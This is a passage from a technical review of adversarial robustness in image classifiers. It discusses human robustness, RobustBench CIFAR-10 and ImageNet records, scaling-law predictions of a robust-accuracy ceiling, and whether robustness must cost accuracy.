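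Measured human robustness, like a network's measured robust accuracy, is only an upper bound, and it fell sharply when researchers used a better network to guide the attack. Salvatore and colleagues describe neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision, but make the same qualification by adding that, at the least, the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Elsayed and colleagues had left open whether people with unlimited time are truly robust or whether attacks on networks just transfer badly to them. For large perturbations, the later experiments favour poor transfer as the explanation. When each pixel value can change by only a few steps, nobody has found a perturbation that reliably makes people misread ordinary photographs, so human vision remains good evidence that recognition can be robust to changes that small.

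### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

If robust networks are possible, better methods should be getting closer to them. The most closely watched measure of progress is accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, which the public leaderboard RobustBench tracks.

| Year | Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.3% | 44.04% |
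| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A 2019 model reached 59.53% robust accuracy, according to RobustBench. Robust accuracy rose by about 27 points from 2017 to 2023 and by about 4 in the following two years. All these networks used adversarial training. The later gains came largely from more training images, most of them made by diffusion models. The 2023 network used 50 million generated images, a thousand times as many as the original training set contained, and the 2024 network used 300 million.

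The 2025 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, in which Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a design that usually needs more data than a convolutional network. They trained it for 10,000 epochs with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images, using a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. A smaller transformer trained for 2,000 epochs reached 71.31%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, their best network was 82.45% accurate on unmodified images and 44.07% accurate under attack.

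Stronger attacks may erase the small differences at the top of the table. One leaderboard entry, MeanSparse, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under the standard AutoAttack, but additional attacks lowered it to 73.10%.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has also improved with scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes a very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, about a billion images from the web. Its accuracy under AutoAttack beat the previous ImageNet records by 11.4 points for the L-infinity norm, 14.2 for L2 and 12.9 for L1. These gains fit the theories that robustness needs more data and larger models than ordinary accuracy does.

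### How far scaling could go

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, tried to predict where this progress ends. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They varied the quality of the images too, by changing the generator and the number of steps it took. For images of a given quality, they fitted the loss under attack to the formula

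$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. Better images lower $B$ and $E$, so the researchers could also estimate the result for generated images that match the real distribution perfectly.

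The formula made useful predictions within the range of computation that Bartoldson and colleagues could test. It implied that earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data used to train them. The researchers therefore trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation as an earlier record network with 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, about a percentage point higher than the larger one. A larger run, with over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, gave the 73.71% in the table.

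The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, which the researchers estimate is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The prediction extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten and assumes that nobody finds a better method than the adversarial training they used. Wu and colleagues' transformer already differs from the convolutional networks used to fit the formula. The prediction is therefore good evidence that scaling up the 2024 approach is impractical, but weak evidence about what other approaches could achieve.

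Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the missing 10% came from attacks that change what the picture shows. In their labelling study, where 727 attacked images were judged invalid, the three team members correctly identified an average of about 64% of the 2,629 images that the network had misclassified. If people also identified all 7,371 remaining images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit for networks. GPT-4 correctly identified 44% of the 2,629 images.

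The closeness of the two figures may be a coincidence. The limit for networks applies to attacks that target each network directly, but the three people saw altered images designed to fool a network, not people. They also misread at least a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack does not account for all their errors.

The study does show that the benchmark causes some of the network's errors. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human judges made the same wrong choice. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimate for people would be 96.46%. Bad labels therefore explain about 7 of the 26 points the network was missing, but the network would still trail people by 17 points.

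These results are compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. A classifier that has memorised the test set can still label a picture "horse" after an attack has made it look like something else to people, and the benchmark would count that label as correct. Perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore possible in principle, but it would require a classifier to label some images differently from how people would.

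### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images from 93.81% to 83.51% and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 43.51%. On Restricted ImageNet, with a much smaller perturbation budget of 0.005, accuracy on unmodified images fell from 93.47% to 90.33%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, it rose from 99.20% to 99.31%.

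Tsipras and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in robust classifiers to the data. They prove that no classifier can be both accurate and robust in a simple model where the data have one reliable feature and many weak ones. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this model overlap, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit. Classes in real image benchmarks are separated by more than twice the largest allowed input change, so the proof does not apply to them. A trade-off could still arise from the patterns a network can actually learn from the available images.

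Theorists also disagree about what would follow if classes did overlap. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that overlap between the class distributions limits the robust accuracy that can be certified. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) is more optimistic, but it assumes that the Bayes-optimal classifier's labels are the true ones. Under that assumption, minimising ordinary and adversarial risk together gives a classifier with the best possible ordinary accuracy, so there is no trade-off. The assumption already contains much of this conclusion, because it counts a change to an input as a real change of class only if the Bayes-optimal classifier's label changes.

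When making a classifier robust lowers its ordinary accuracy, the size of the drop can depend on which robust classifier training produces. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which several classifiers have the lowest possible adversarial risk but different ordinary accuracy. Choosing the most accurate of these would reduce the drop.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation is a large part of the problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images, 50 points higher than on test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage overfitting. With TRADES on street-number images, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66%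 ordinary accuracy, so dropout roughly halved the accuracy lost by using TRADES. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the best robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% with TRADES but did not improve robustness with standard adversarial training.

More data has a larger effect. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for the same number of epochs on different mixtures of the original CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which gives slightly higher figures than AutoAttack.

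| Share of generated images | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Robust and ordinary accuracy rose together, which suggests that making a model more robust doesn't always reduce its ordinary accuracy. Transformers overfit badly on small datasets, so the 77.16% result overstates how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy in other networks. The comparison still shows that much of the loss researchers measured with only the original 50,000 images came from a shortage of data.

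Training for robustness still seems to lower ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified images. TRADES has a setting that controls how much weight training gives to robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, using generated data throughout, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%, after peaking at 71.31% at a setting of 3. Their best network's ordinary accuracy, 95.76%, is slightly above what Mądry and colleagues' network reached with ordinary training in 2017, but the best ordinary classifiers now score close to 100%. Measuring the remaining loss of accuracy properly would require training the same transformer on the same generated images without any attacks.
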